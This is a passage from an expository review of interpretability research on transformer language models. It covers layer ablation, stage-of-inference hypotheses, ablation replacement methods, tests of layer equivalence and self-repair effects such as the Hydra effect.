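*Residual sharpening.* In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, the feed-forward output vectors are longest, and predictions generally become more confident. Lad and colleagues tested this stage by taking a block of five neighbouring layers and running each layer twice before moving on to the next. Repeating blocks in the upper half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated than the intact model's, and repeating earlier blocks did so less. Greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, but repeating layers at about 80–90%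 of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. Of the evidence for the four stages, this comes closest to showing that layers at a certain depth cause the effect their stage is named after.

The conference abstract, titled *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration" and describes the scheme as a hypothesis. The full title still ends with the question "Stages of Inference?"

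The evidence for this view comes mainly from small models. Of the 16 models tested, only Pythia 6.9B has much more than 3 billion parameters. The figures for surviving predictions come only from GPT-2 and Pythia models, while the newer Qwen and Llama models provide evidence about neurons, probes and the logit lens. Researchers have since run similar removal tests on larger models, but without the full set of measurements used to name the stages.

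### The parts that a model cannot lose

Early layers are also especially sensitive to removal at 70 billion parameters. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) bypassed individual attention and feed-forward sublayers in three models and measured accuracy on six question-answering tests. In each model, three sublayers mattered far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call these sublayers "cornerstone layers", although each is only half a layer as this report uses the term.

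| Model | Average drop without one cornerstone sublayer | Average drop without one other sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Both sublayers of the first layer are cornerstones in all three models. Each model has one other cornerstone, a feed-forward sublayer. It is in the second layer in Llama 3 8B and, according to the paper's table, in Mixtral, and in the fourth layer in Llama 3 70B. Removing one cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models' performance to chance, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests.

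Removing one part at a time can give a distorted picture when parts depend on one another. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi therefore also estimated each sublayer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sublayers, S is any set of sublayers that leaves out sublayer i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score of a model that runs only the sublayers in S. The formula gives the average rise in score from adding sublayer i, taken over every possible order of adding the sublayers one by one.

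In the three-layer toy model, bypassing the layers one at a time lowers the stream's final value by 1.65, 1.1 and 0.3. These losses add up to 3.05, but the three layers together raise the stream by 2.3. The sum is larger because each loss includes what the other layers would have done with the missing update. The Shapley values are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.19, which add up to 2.3.

A real model has too many combinations of sublayers to try them all, so Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four sublayers at a time and sampled only neighbouring ones, which they admit may bias the estimates. The top three sublayers received 29% of the total in Llama 3 8B and 37% in Llama 3 70B, compared with about 5% and 2% if all sublayers had equal shares.

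The harm from removing a layer does not fade gradually with depth, as it should if early layers mattered only because their errors can spread through more later layers. In Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward sublayer of the fourth layer matters more than those of the second and third, which have more layers above them. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi suggest that the cornerstones turn the raw embeddings into the form that every later layer needs, much as Lad and colleagues say of the first layer. They suspect that the other sublayers have overlapping functions, so that each contributes little alone but the group may contribute a great deal. They offer both ideas as hypotheses for others to test.

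### Changing the order of the middle layers

If the middle layers work in sequence, running them in the wrong order should seriously harm the model's performance. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, without finetuning. The title compares layers to a line of painters who share a canvas, each adding a few strokes or passing it on unchanged. They altered a block of middle layers, leaving equal numbers of layers untouched at the bottom and top, and repeated this with wider and wider blocks. The table lists the treatments from most to least harmful.

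| Treatment | What happens to the block |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The centre layer's weights replace those of every layer in the block |
| Skip | No layer in the block runs |
| Parallel | All layers receive the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| Reverse | The layers run from last to first |
| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled order, averaged over ten shuffles |
| Looped parallel | The parallel step runs three times, each time on its own output |

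Performance soon fell to the level of guessing when the centre layer was repeated, but declined more gradually under the other treatments. The middle layers therefore cannot all compute the same function, or the copies would have changed nothing. But skipping the block removes the same layers and does much less harm, so most of the damage must come from what the copies add. Sun and colleagues found that repetition pushes the stream away from the range of vectors that the upper layers can use.

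Reversing or shuffling the layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers still contribute when they run out of order, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of jobs. The altered block is always in the centre of the stack, so it spans the halfway point, where Lad and colleagues place the change from feature engineering to prediction. Reversing the block makes some prediction layers run before some feature-building ones. If prediction layers could work only with finished features, even a narrow reversal should have ruined performance. The gradual decline suggests that the layers' function changes slowly around the middle and that many layers can do part of their work early or late.

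Running the parallel step several times worked better than running it once, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers add something only after others have supplied the right input, as a painter of wheels might wait for a car. Simple arithmetic may explain part of the result. If each of M layers receives the stream h and returns h plus its own update, the average of their outputs is

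h + (f₁(h) + f₂(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

A single parallel step therefore adds only 1/M of the summed updates, so a block with more layers needs more repeats to add as much as the layers normally would.

Order mattered most for mathematics. When layers ran in parallel, scores fell steeply on GSM8K but held up on other tests. In one example, the altered model set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong, writing 50.50 for 16.50 × 3. A later step in such a calculation may need the result of an earlier one within the same pass, although one example is weak evidence for that.

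These results only partly extend beyond small models. In Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, skipping the same share of the stack led to similar losses. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B under the various treatments, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order. Sun and colleagues also compared the stream at every depth and found separate groups of similar vectors at the beginning, middle and end. The end group was a single layer in Pythia models of every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Like the removal tests, these comparisons show one large middle region covering most of the stack and no clear fourth stage.

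### Which earlier updates later layers use

Another way to look for a sequence is to ask which layers supply information that later layers use. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this on mathematics problems from GSM8K. Like Csordás and colleagues, they disturbed an earlier layer s and recorded the fraction, here called D, by which the update of a later layer l changed. They did this in three ways:

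- *Removal throughout.* The model skips layer s both while it reads the prompt and while it writes the answer. The change in a later layer includes every indirect effect that passes through the layers between.
- *Removal during reading only.* Layer s runs normally once the model starts writing. Any later effect must come through what the model stored while reading the prompt, which its attention sublayers consult as it writes.
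- *Subtraction from one input.* The model first runs normally. The experimenters then subtract the update of layer s from the input of layer l and rerun only layer l. This tests whether layer l itself responds to that update.

In the toy model, bypassing layer 1 reduces layer 3's input from 3 to 1.5, so layer 3 adds 0.15 instead of 0.3 and D is 0.5. If we instead subtract layer 1's update from layer 3's input, that input is 2, so layer 3 adds 0.2 and D is about 0.33. Bypassing has a larger effect because layer 2 also adds less when layer 1 is missing.

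With each method, disturbing the middle layers tended to change later updates the most. Measuring the effect of subtraction only on the tokens the model had written gave the same pattern. The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information, while the middle layers turn it into something more abstract.

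This result and the finding that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer can both hold, because D measures changes inside the model, whereas Lad and colleagues measured changes in its predictions on ordinary text. Later layers can write different updates and still rank the same token first. It is harder to explain why the outer layers had less effect under full removal, given that losing the first layer wrecks so many models. Another weakness of the subtraction test is that removing a long update disturbs the next layer more than removing a short one, whatever information each contains.

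Two other experiments strengthen the case for the middle layers. In one, the researchers wrote short sequences that followed the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the pattern from a layer's update using one set of words, then tested it on a set with no words in common. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the word had become harder to detect. This result comes from a different kind of test and fits the idea that the middle layers do feature engineering.

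In the other experiment, Zhang, Shen and colleagues scored attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or merely preserve it, based on how the strength of their outputs varied together over time. The combining heads were most common in the interior layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell faster when the researchers removed the combining heads first than when they removed heads at random, and it fell least when they removed the preserving heads first.

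### Boundaries drawn after the fact

Lad and colleagues drew the boundaries between their stages after seeing curves plotted against depth. Any set of such curves will bend somewhere, so a researcher can always divide them at the bends and name the parts. They concede that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that an individual token may depart from the average pattern.

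Other researchers have divided the stack differently. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes stages of conceptualization, reasoning and textualization, based on how similar the model's internal vectors are at different depths. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes another three-stage scheme, by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, and adds that mixing of information between tokens often peaks in early layers but can also be high in the middle layers of Llama models. For mathematical word problems, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses four stages specific to that task and sets their boundaries separately for each model. These schemes need not conflict, because a model could do several things at the same depth, but their variety suggests that the number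 of stages depends partly on what researchers measure.

A flexible definition can also make a stage hard to disprove. Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe a middle region that starts early in Qwen3-4B, alternates with other kinds of layer in Llama 3.1 8B, and is broad and noisy in Gemma 3 12B. They count all three patterns as support for a middle stage, but say little about what pattern would count against one.

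Still, the objection does not apply equally to every stage. Lad and colleagues predicted, and then found, that early attention favours nearby tokens. The first layer's special status is also well supported, since separate groups have found it in removal tests on models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data and reports that most of them are also highly sensitive to losing their first layer. Two of them, TabICL and LimiX-2M, cope better with losing early layers, which the paper attributes to the strong features they produce before the first transformer layer runs. This fits the view that the first layer finishes the embedding, since that layer should matter less when another part of the model has already done so. But the later stages fall at different depths in tabular models than in language models, so the paper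 renames them.

The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling is the least certain, because removing a layer on either side of it does little visible harm. A better test would check what the model loses as well as how much. Removing layers below the boundary should make word meanings harder for a probe to detect in later layers. Removing layers above it should leave those meanings intact but make the model worse at predicting the next token.

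## The view that the result depends on the method of removal

Other researchers think the damage from removing a layer depends as much on how the experimenter removes it as on the layer itself, whereas proponents of the previous two views attribute the damage to the layer. An early sign that the method matters came from the painters experiment, where filling a block with copies of one layer did far more harm than skipping the block.

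On this view, a removal score reflects the layer itself, whatever stands in for it, and the reaction of the layers above.

### What to put in place of a missing output

The layers above a removed component still receive a vector, so an experimenter must replace the component's output with some value. Bypassing a layer replaces its update with zero. Researchers who study attention heads and sublayers also use other values.

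| Method | Value written in place of the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | The component's output on another, randomly chosen input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones |

Replacing a component's output with zero, with its mean, or with its output on another input can give very different damage scores for the same loss of information. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, later layers pass that number straight to the model's output, and we measure damage as the squared error. Replacing the number with zero gives an error of 16 on half the inputs and 36 on the rest, or 26 on average. Replacing it with the mean, 5, gives an error of 1 on every input. Resampling, which uses the component's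 output on a randomly chosen input, gives no error when that value matches the original and an error of 4 when it doesn't, or 2 on average. The loss of information is the same in all three cases because none of the replacement values depends on the current input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the varying part. A large drop in performance under zero ablation may therefore mean only that later layers need a constant that a fixed vector could supply.

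Replacing a layer's output with zero can disrupt later layers, because a trained model may never produce that value. The later layers learned their weights on streams that contained the usual contribution of every earlier layer. Without one of those contributions, they may receive vectors that no training text would have produced, and training never shaped their response to such vectors. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of harm "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information about the input. A replacement value can spoof by making the model treat the input as a different one, or by being inconsistent with the rest of the stream. Even a component's mean output can spoof. If a component only ever writes 0 or 10, its mean could be 5, a value that later layers never received from it during training.

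Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and so look for the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss of M(x, a) measured against M(x)

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. Zero, mean and resample ablation can never do less harm than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search for a* covers them. The harm from resampling is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the harm from the best one. None of these values carries information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all harm above the minimum to spoofing. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods,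 does the same and allows up to 1,000 steps.

They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They used counterfactual ablation as the reference method. It replaces a component's output with its output for the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the sentence intact, so it is less likely to disrupt later layers, but each task needs a suitable second sentence. The table compares the methods by how much harm they do when applied to the median component and by how closely their rankings of the components match the ranking from counterfactual ablation. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

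| Method | Harm, as a multiple of the harm from optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation exaggerated the harm and also changed which components seemed important. But the test covered one small model, one task and components smaller than a layer. Optimal ablation, by contrast, may make a component look less important than it is, because when every prompt asks for a name, a constant that favours names helps the model with the task.

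For whole layers, the argument gives more reason to doubt large scores than small ones. Optimal ablation cannot do more harm than a bypass, so a middle layer that can be bypassed with little harm would also look unimportant by Li and Janson's measure. The severe harm from bypassing the first layer is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from feeding unfamiliar vectors to every later layer. Replacing the first layer's whole update with a mean or an optimal constant would help to separate that effect from the loss of the layer's computation, but Li and Janson compared methods only on attention heads and feed-forward sublayers.

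### Misleading successes

Zeroing can also make components look better than they are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports two tests on the components that seem to produce a given prediction. When the experimenters replaced those components, zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. Zeroing everything else also removes the components that lower the predicted token's score, so that score can end up higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) likewise finds that, when zeros replace the missing attention heads, results vary more in keep-only tests than in removal tests.

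The replacement value can affect the ranking of methods as well as components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for estimating which parts of a model matter. Several gradient-based methods do well when the test substitutes values from another input, but much worse when it substitutes zeros.

An ablation can also fail to remove what it is meant to remove. In one common test, researchers use a probe to find the direction in the stream that encodes some property, delete that direction, and take a drop in the model's accuracy as a sign that it needed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each deletion, and it matched the original probe's accuracy every time. In one case the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one scored 0.988. This can happen if, for example, the vector is (y, y). Deleting the first number destroys the old probe's signal,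 but a new probe can read y from the second. The model's accuracy then depends on which copy the later layers use, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether the model needs y.

Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy on the task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. In every pretrained model, the property was easiest to read several layers above the layer where deleting a single direction did the most damage. This gap matters for the proposed stages because Lad and colleagues locate feature engineering partly by where a probe for word meaning peaks. Jiang worked with small models and artificial tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, so the gap may differ in larger models. Bypassing a layer has a similar weakness, because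 it removes the layer's update, but earlier layers may already have written the same information to the stream.

### Repeating a study with a different ablation

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran a whole study twice to find out how much the replacement value matters. They studied circuits, which are small sets of components that seem to carry out a task. The study covered six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

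For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every attention head and feed-forward sublayer and selected the top 10%. The components selected for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. As a control, they removed a random set with the same number of heads and sublayers.

Removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing the random set, but removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more harm than removing another task's. However, the neurons varied so much between examples of the same task that the shared ones made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

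Li and Subramani then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The differences became 1.6 and 36.1 points, so both conclusions held. Across all pairs of tasks and all five models, the accuracy drops under the two ablation methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and sublayers and 0.86 for neurons. This agreement is much closer than Li and Janson's results for zero ablation would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani removed whole groups of components and counted wrong answers, whereas Li and Janson removed components one at a time and measured changes in the predicted probabilities.

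How the components were chosen mattered far more than the replacement value. The figures above come from EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each component. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and another gradient-based method, RelP, had only 23% of their combined components in common, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common. Compared with removing a random set of components, removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy by a further 56% of the model's original accuracy when EAP-IG chose the circuit, but by only 11% when RelP did. A study's results can therefore be stable under two replacement values and still depend on how the components were chosen.

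### Four tests of whether two layers are equivalent

People often call two layers redundant or equivalent without saying how they would test it. Garcia separates four tests: replacement (a copy), interchange (a swap), deletion, and averaging, which merges the two layers' weights. Garcia measures the first two with KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over a set of prompts:

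replacement distance = the larger of KL(intact ‖ copy of j in place of i) and KL(intact ‖ copy of i in place of j)

interchange distance = KL(intact ‖ i and j exchanged)

Replacing one layer with a copy of another takes two measurements, because copying layer 4 over layer 5 may do more harm than copying layer 5 over layer 4. Garcia uses the worse of the two results. Exchanging two layers takes only one measurement because the result is the same in both directions.

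In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 pairs of layers had a replacement distance below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for a meaningful difference. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5 (0.036 on average, 0.25 at worst). Interchange gave similar results in this model, but averaging did not. Removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, whereas averaging it with layer 4 raised perplexity by 677%. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with different internal arrangements, and averaging then combines unrelated numbers.

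In Qwen3-8B, replacement and interchange gave different results. None of the 102 layer pairs Garcia tested had a replacement distance below 0.10, while 18 had an interchange distance below that threshold. For layers 25 and 26, the distance was 0.334 by replacement and 0.056 by interchange. The replacement distance suggests that the two layers do clearly different things, while the interchange distance suggests that their order hardly matters. Both can be true, as in the toy model, where swapping the two layers leaves the output unchanged but replacing one with a copy of the other changes it.

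Both layers still run after an interchange, which might be expected always to make it less harmful. Garcia replies that this cannot fully explain the difference, because the two distances nearly agree in GPT-2 and in an untrained Pythia-1.4B. The average gap in Pythia-1.4B was 0.034 before training and 0.403 after it. However, the untrained model is weak evidence, because its predictions are almost random whatever anyone does to its layers, so no test could produce a large gap.

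Garcia then used several scores to choose which layers to remove. One was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' vectors are across a set of inputs. Another came from SLEB, a pruning method that scores each layer by its effect on the model's output and, in the version shown here, rescores the remaining layers after every removal. The table gives the rise in perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text.

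| Score used to choose layers | Qwen3-8B, one removed | Qwen3-8B, three removed | Llama-3.1-8B, one removed | Llama-3.1-8B, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

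When one layer was removed from Qwen3-8B, CKA selected layer 7 and interchange selected layer 17. Removing layer 17 did about a quarter as much damage as removing layer 7. CKA and replacement both did worse than a random choice. Garcia concludes that comparing layers' vectors is a poor guide to which layers a model can do without. But Block Influence also compares vectors, and it selected layer 17 as well. It fell behind only when Garcia removed more layers.

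The advantage of interchange on Qwen3-8B also depends partly on where the removed layers are. The 10.2% in the table comes from removing all three layers from one region in the middle of the stack. When Garcia used the same score but spread the removals out, the rise was 15.3%, close to the 17.2% from choosing layers at random. In GPT-2 Medium, though, spreading out the removals worked better.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the interchange and replacement tests tied. When three layers were removed, perplexity rose by almost the same amount whether they were layers 9, 10 and 11, selected using replacement, or layers 24, 25 and 26, selected using interchange. Neither test did noticeably better than a random choice. Several different sets of layers could therefore be removed with about the same effect on perplexity, at least on this text.

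The toy model is a counterexample to Garcia's explanation of why a low interchange distance should make a layer safe to remove. Garcia argues that if two layers give the same result in either order, neither depends much on the other's output, so the model can lose the weaker one. In the toy model, the layers give the same result in any order, but layer 3 adds less when layer 2 is missing, and removing layer 2 reduces the output by a third. Garcia accepts that the link between the score and safe removal is supported by experiments, not proof.

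The paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its figures are inconsistent. One table gives a rise of 260% after removing five layers from Qwen3-8B using Block Influence, while another gives 138% for the same text and settings. For GPT-2 Medium, Garcia reports a negative correlation between distance and the damage from removal but describes it as if it were positive. The main comparison includes Mistral-7B as a third model, but its replacement results repeat the layers chosen by interchange. One clear case is enough to support the central finding that the choice of test can change which layers look removable, and the difference between interchange and replacement on Qwen3-8B was much larger than the estimated error. How often this happens in other models is far less certain.

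### The size of the update and the response to its loss

Even when every experiment uses a bypass, two layers can get the same score for different reasons. One may write a large update that later layers make little use of, while another writes a small update that they depend on heavily. *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) separates the size of the update from later layers' dependence on it and tracks both during training.

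In the toy model, layer 2 raises the stream from 2 to 3, so bypassing it removes an update of 1, a third of the stream's length after that layer. Layer 3 multiplies its input by 1.1, so the output falls by 1.1. Now suppose that, later in training, layer 2 adds 2 instead of 1, and layer 3 multiplies by only 1.05. The missing update is now half the stream's length after layer 2, and the output falls by 2.1. The damage from bypassing layer 2 has almost doubled, although layer 3 amplifies a given change slightly less.

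Tao and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-160M. They used six copies of the model, each trained from a different random start, and compared an early checkpoint (step 14,000) with the final one (step 143,000). They bypassed each layer except the first and last. On average, the bypass changed the top-ranked token at 29.0% of positions in the early checkpoint and 36.9% in the final one. The relative size of the missing update also grew, from 0.395 to 0.593, with an increase in all six copies.

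To measure the response of later layers separately, they had to disturb both checkpoints by the same amount. For each token and layer, they took the smaller of the two missing updates, measured relative to the length of the stream. They scaled both updates to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that size, subtracted them from the layer's output, and measured the change in the final prediction with Jensen-Shannon divergence. Averaged over the four sizes, the response fell slightly, from 0.0290 to 0.0264, and fell in five of the six copies.

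The matched test suggests that the layers of Pythia-160M were writing larger updates and that later layers responded slightly less to a disturbance of equal size. The bypass scores alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that the rest of the model had become more sensitive to losing a layer. The change in later layers' response depends on the size of the disturbance, so one number can't describe their sensitivity. During training, the response rose for the smallest disturbances, showed no clear change at half size, and fell for the two largest.

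OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaved differently. The missing updates stayed almost the same size, at 0.393 and then 0.392, while the matched response fell by about 3% and the damage from a real bypass fell by about 23%. Disturbances of equal size can still differ in other ways, because each checkpoint keeps its own directions and its own stream. Tao and colleagues therefore do not claim to separate the damage caused by the update from the damage caused by later layers. Their OLMo-2 result also comes from a single training run.

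The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-2 tolerates a missing layer better than Pythia, but that could be because its layers make smaller updates relative to the residual stream, because its later layers react less to the change, or both. Top-1 agreement after a bypass doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether layers keep their rank as their scores change. They ranked the layers of five models (three sizes of OLMo-2, SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia 1.4B) at five checkpoints during training, using general text for all five models and also mathematics and code for three. The median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 between the first and the last. So the order of the layers changes slowly, even though their scores can change a great deal.

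The layers that an engineer would prune can change even when the ranks across the whole stack are moderately correlated. For SmolLM2 on general text, the layers' ranks at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of 0.639, but only one of the five layers whose removal did the least harm at the first checkpoint was still in that group at the last. Pythia 1.4B gave the same result.

### Where different methods agree

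Supporters of removal experiments can answer that these problems are testable. If a result came only from the side effects of one removal method, a method with different side effects should not reproduce it. Agreement between several methods restores some confidence, and researchers have found such agreement in several cases.

The clearest cases involve components whose removal does a lot of harm. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. Zeroing them lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 40.6, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. The drops on an arithmetic test were 60.2 and 55.4, while general ability fell by only 1.0 with either method. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6, so the damage depends on which heads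 are removed.

The first layer's importance also persists, at least in part, across methods of removal. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 Small's first layer ranked highest for recalling facts whether the experimenters replaced its output with zero, its mean output or its output on a paired prompt. Unfamiliar zeros therefore cannot be the only reason the first layer matters so much in GPT-2. The result does not show how much they add to the damage, and it does not cover the larger models in which researchers have only bypassed the first layer.

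Changing the measure of damage made little difference in Tao and colleagues' experiments. In Pythia-160M, the rise in damage during training appeared in all six copies with every measure used: the number of changed top-ranked tokens, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the loss on the correct token. This rules out near-ties between two tokens as the only cause of the rise. But all of these measures compare predictions on ordinary text, so they could all fail to detect the same loss of ability.

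Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Interchange and SLEB both select layers from the middle of Qwen3-8B, which Garcia treats as mutual confirmation. The two methods use different calculations, but both judge layers by the model's next-token predictions, and SLEB chose its layers using text from the same collection that Garcia then used to measure perplexity. Their agreement is good evidence that the model can do without those layers on such text, but weaker evidence that the layers do little in general.

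Different methods of removal can also all give poor results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well experiments on GPT-2 Small can find backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, removing heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753 across four replacement values. A method that accounts for which other heads are already missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four values.

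## Redundancy or compensation when a removed layer is not missed

Because backup heads exist, any removal score near zero is ambiguous. If a model does almost as well without a layer, the layer may have been idle, another layer may have been doing the same work all along, or later layers may have changed their output in a way that made up for the loss. The difference may not matter to an engineer who only wants a smaller model, but a researcher can't tell from the score alone how much, if anything, the layer does.

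### Direct, total and compensatory effects

Researchers separate these possibilities by splitting the effect of a removal into parts. The total effect is the change in the output when they remove a component and let everything after it recompute. Most of the removal scores in the previous sections measure the total effect.

The direct effect is what the component's update adds to the model's output while every other component keeps its normal output. Researchers can calculate this without removing anything, because the final stream is a sum of updates. They multiply the update by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with the whole stream, and keep the scaling of the last normalisation at its normal value.

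The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in what later components contribute directly. Together these give

change in logit = − direct effect + compensatory effect

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer, but removing the layer lowers that logit by only 0.5. Changes in later components then offset 1.5 of the reduction (−0.5 = −2.0 + 1.5). The compensatory effect can also be negative, as in the toy model, where bypassing layer 2 lowers the output by more than the layer's update adds.

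An offset of 1.5 can come about in two very different ways:

| | Layer adds | Later component adds, intact model | Later component adds, layer removed | Combined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| Erasure | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 → 0 |

The logit falls by 0.5 in both rows. A backup component replaces most of the layer's missing contribution, whereas an erasing component had been cancelling most of that contribution and stops when there is nothing left to cancel. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction with a two-part toy model and reports signs of both effects in a real model.

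### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They ablated every attention and feed-forward sublayer, one at a time, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. After each ablation, they recorded how much each later sublayer added to the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

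They expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the sublayer's own contribution and may also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and sublayers, the total loss was smaller. In one example, when they ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 added much more to the leading token than usual, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they say the replacement is usually incomplete.

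Late feed-forward sublayers instead showed the erasure pattern. Many of them lowered the logit of the leading token in the intact model, and lowered it less when an attention sublayer that promoted this token was missing.

In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable for the attention sublayer of layer 23, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. But almost all of the response at that depth came from feed-forward sublayers that damped the token less, so this "self-repair" was mostly reduced erasure. Other attention sublayers contributed more when the ablated one was earlier in the stack.

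The comparison is less informative near either end of the network. Early sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output mainly through later layers. The last few sublayers have little after them that could compensate.

An earlier study of GPT-2 Small suggested that models learn backups because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They guess that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they have no direct evidence for this.

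These results seem to conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that skipping a layer in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed later updates. But they measured the change in the whole update, while the Hydra experiments measured the update's effect on a single token's logit. A small change in a later update could still shift that logit noticeably. The two groups also used different models and kinds of prompt.

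Looking at one logit also has a drawback, because a later sublayer might restore that logit without restoring other information that the missing sublayer supplied. McGrath and colleagues say that testing this would take experiments with several ablations at once.

### How complete the repair is

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a model does, and an entire sublayer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on general text. Their main experiment used a million tokens from the Pile and the model Pythia-1B, and they repeated it on models of other sizes and families. They define

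self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

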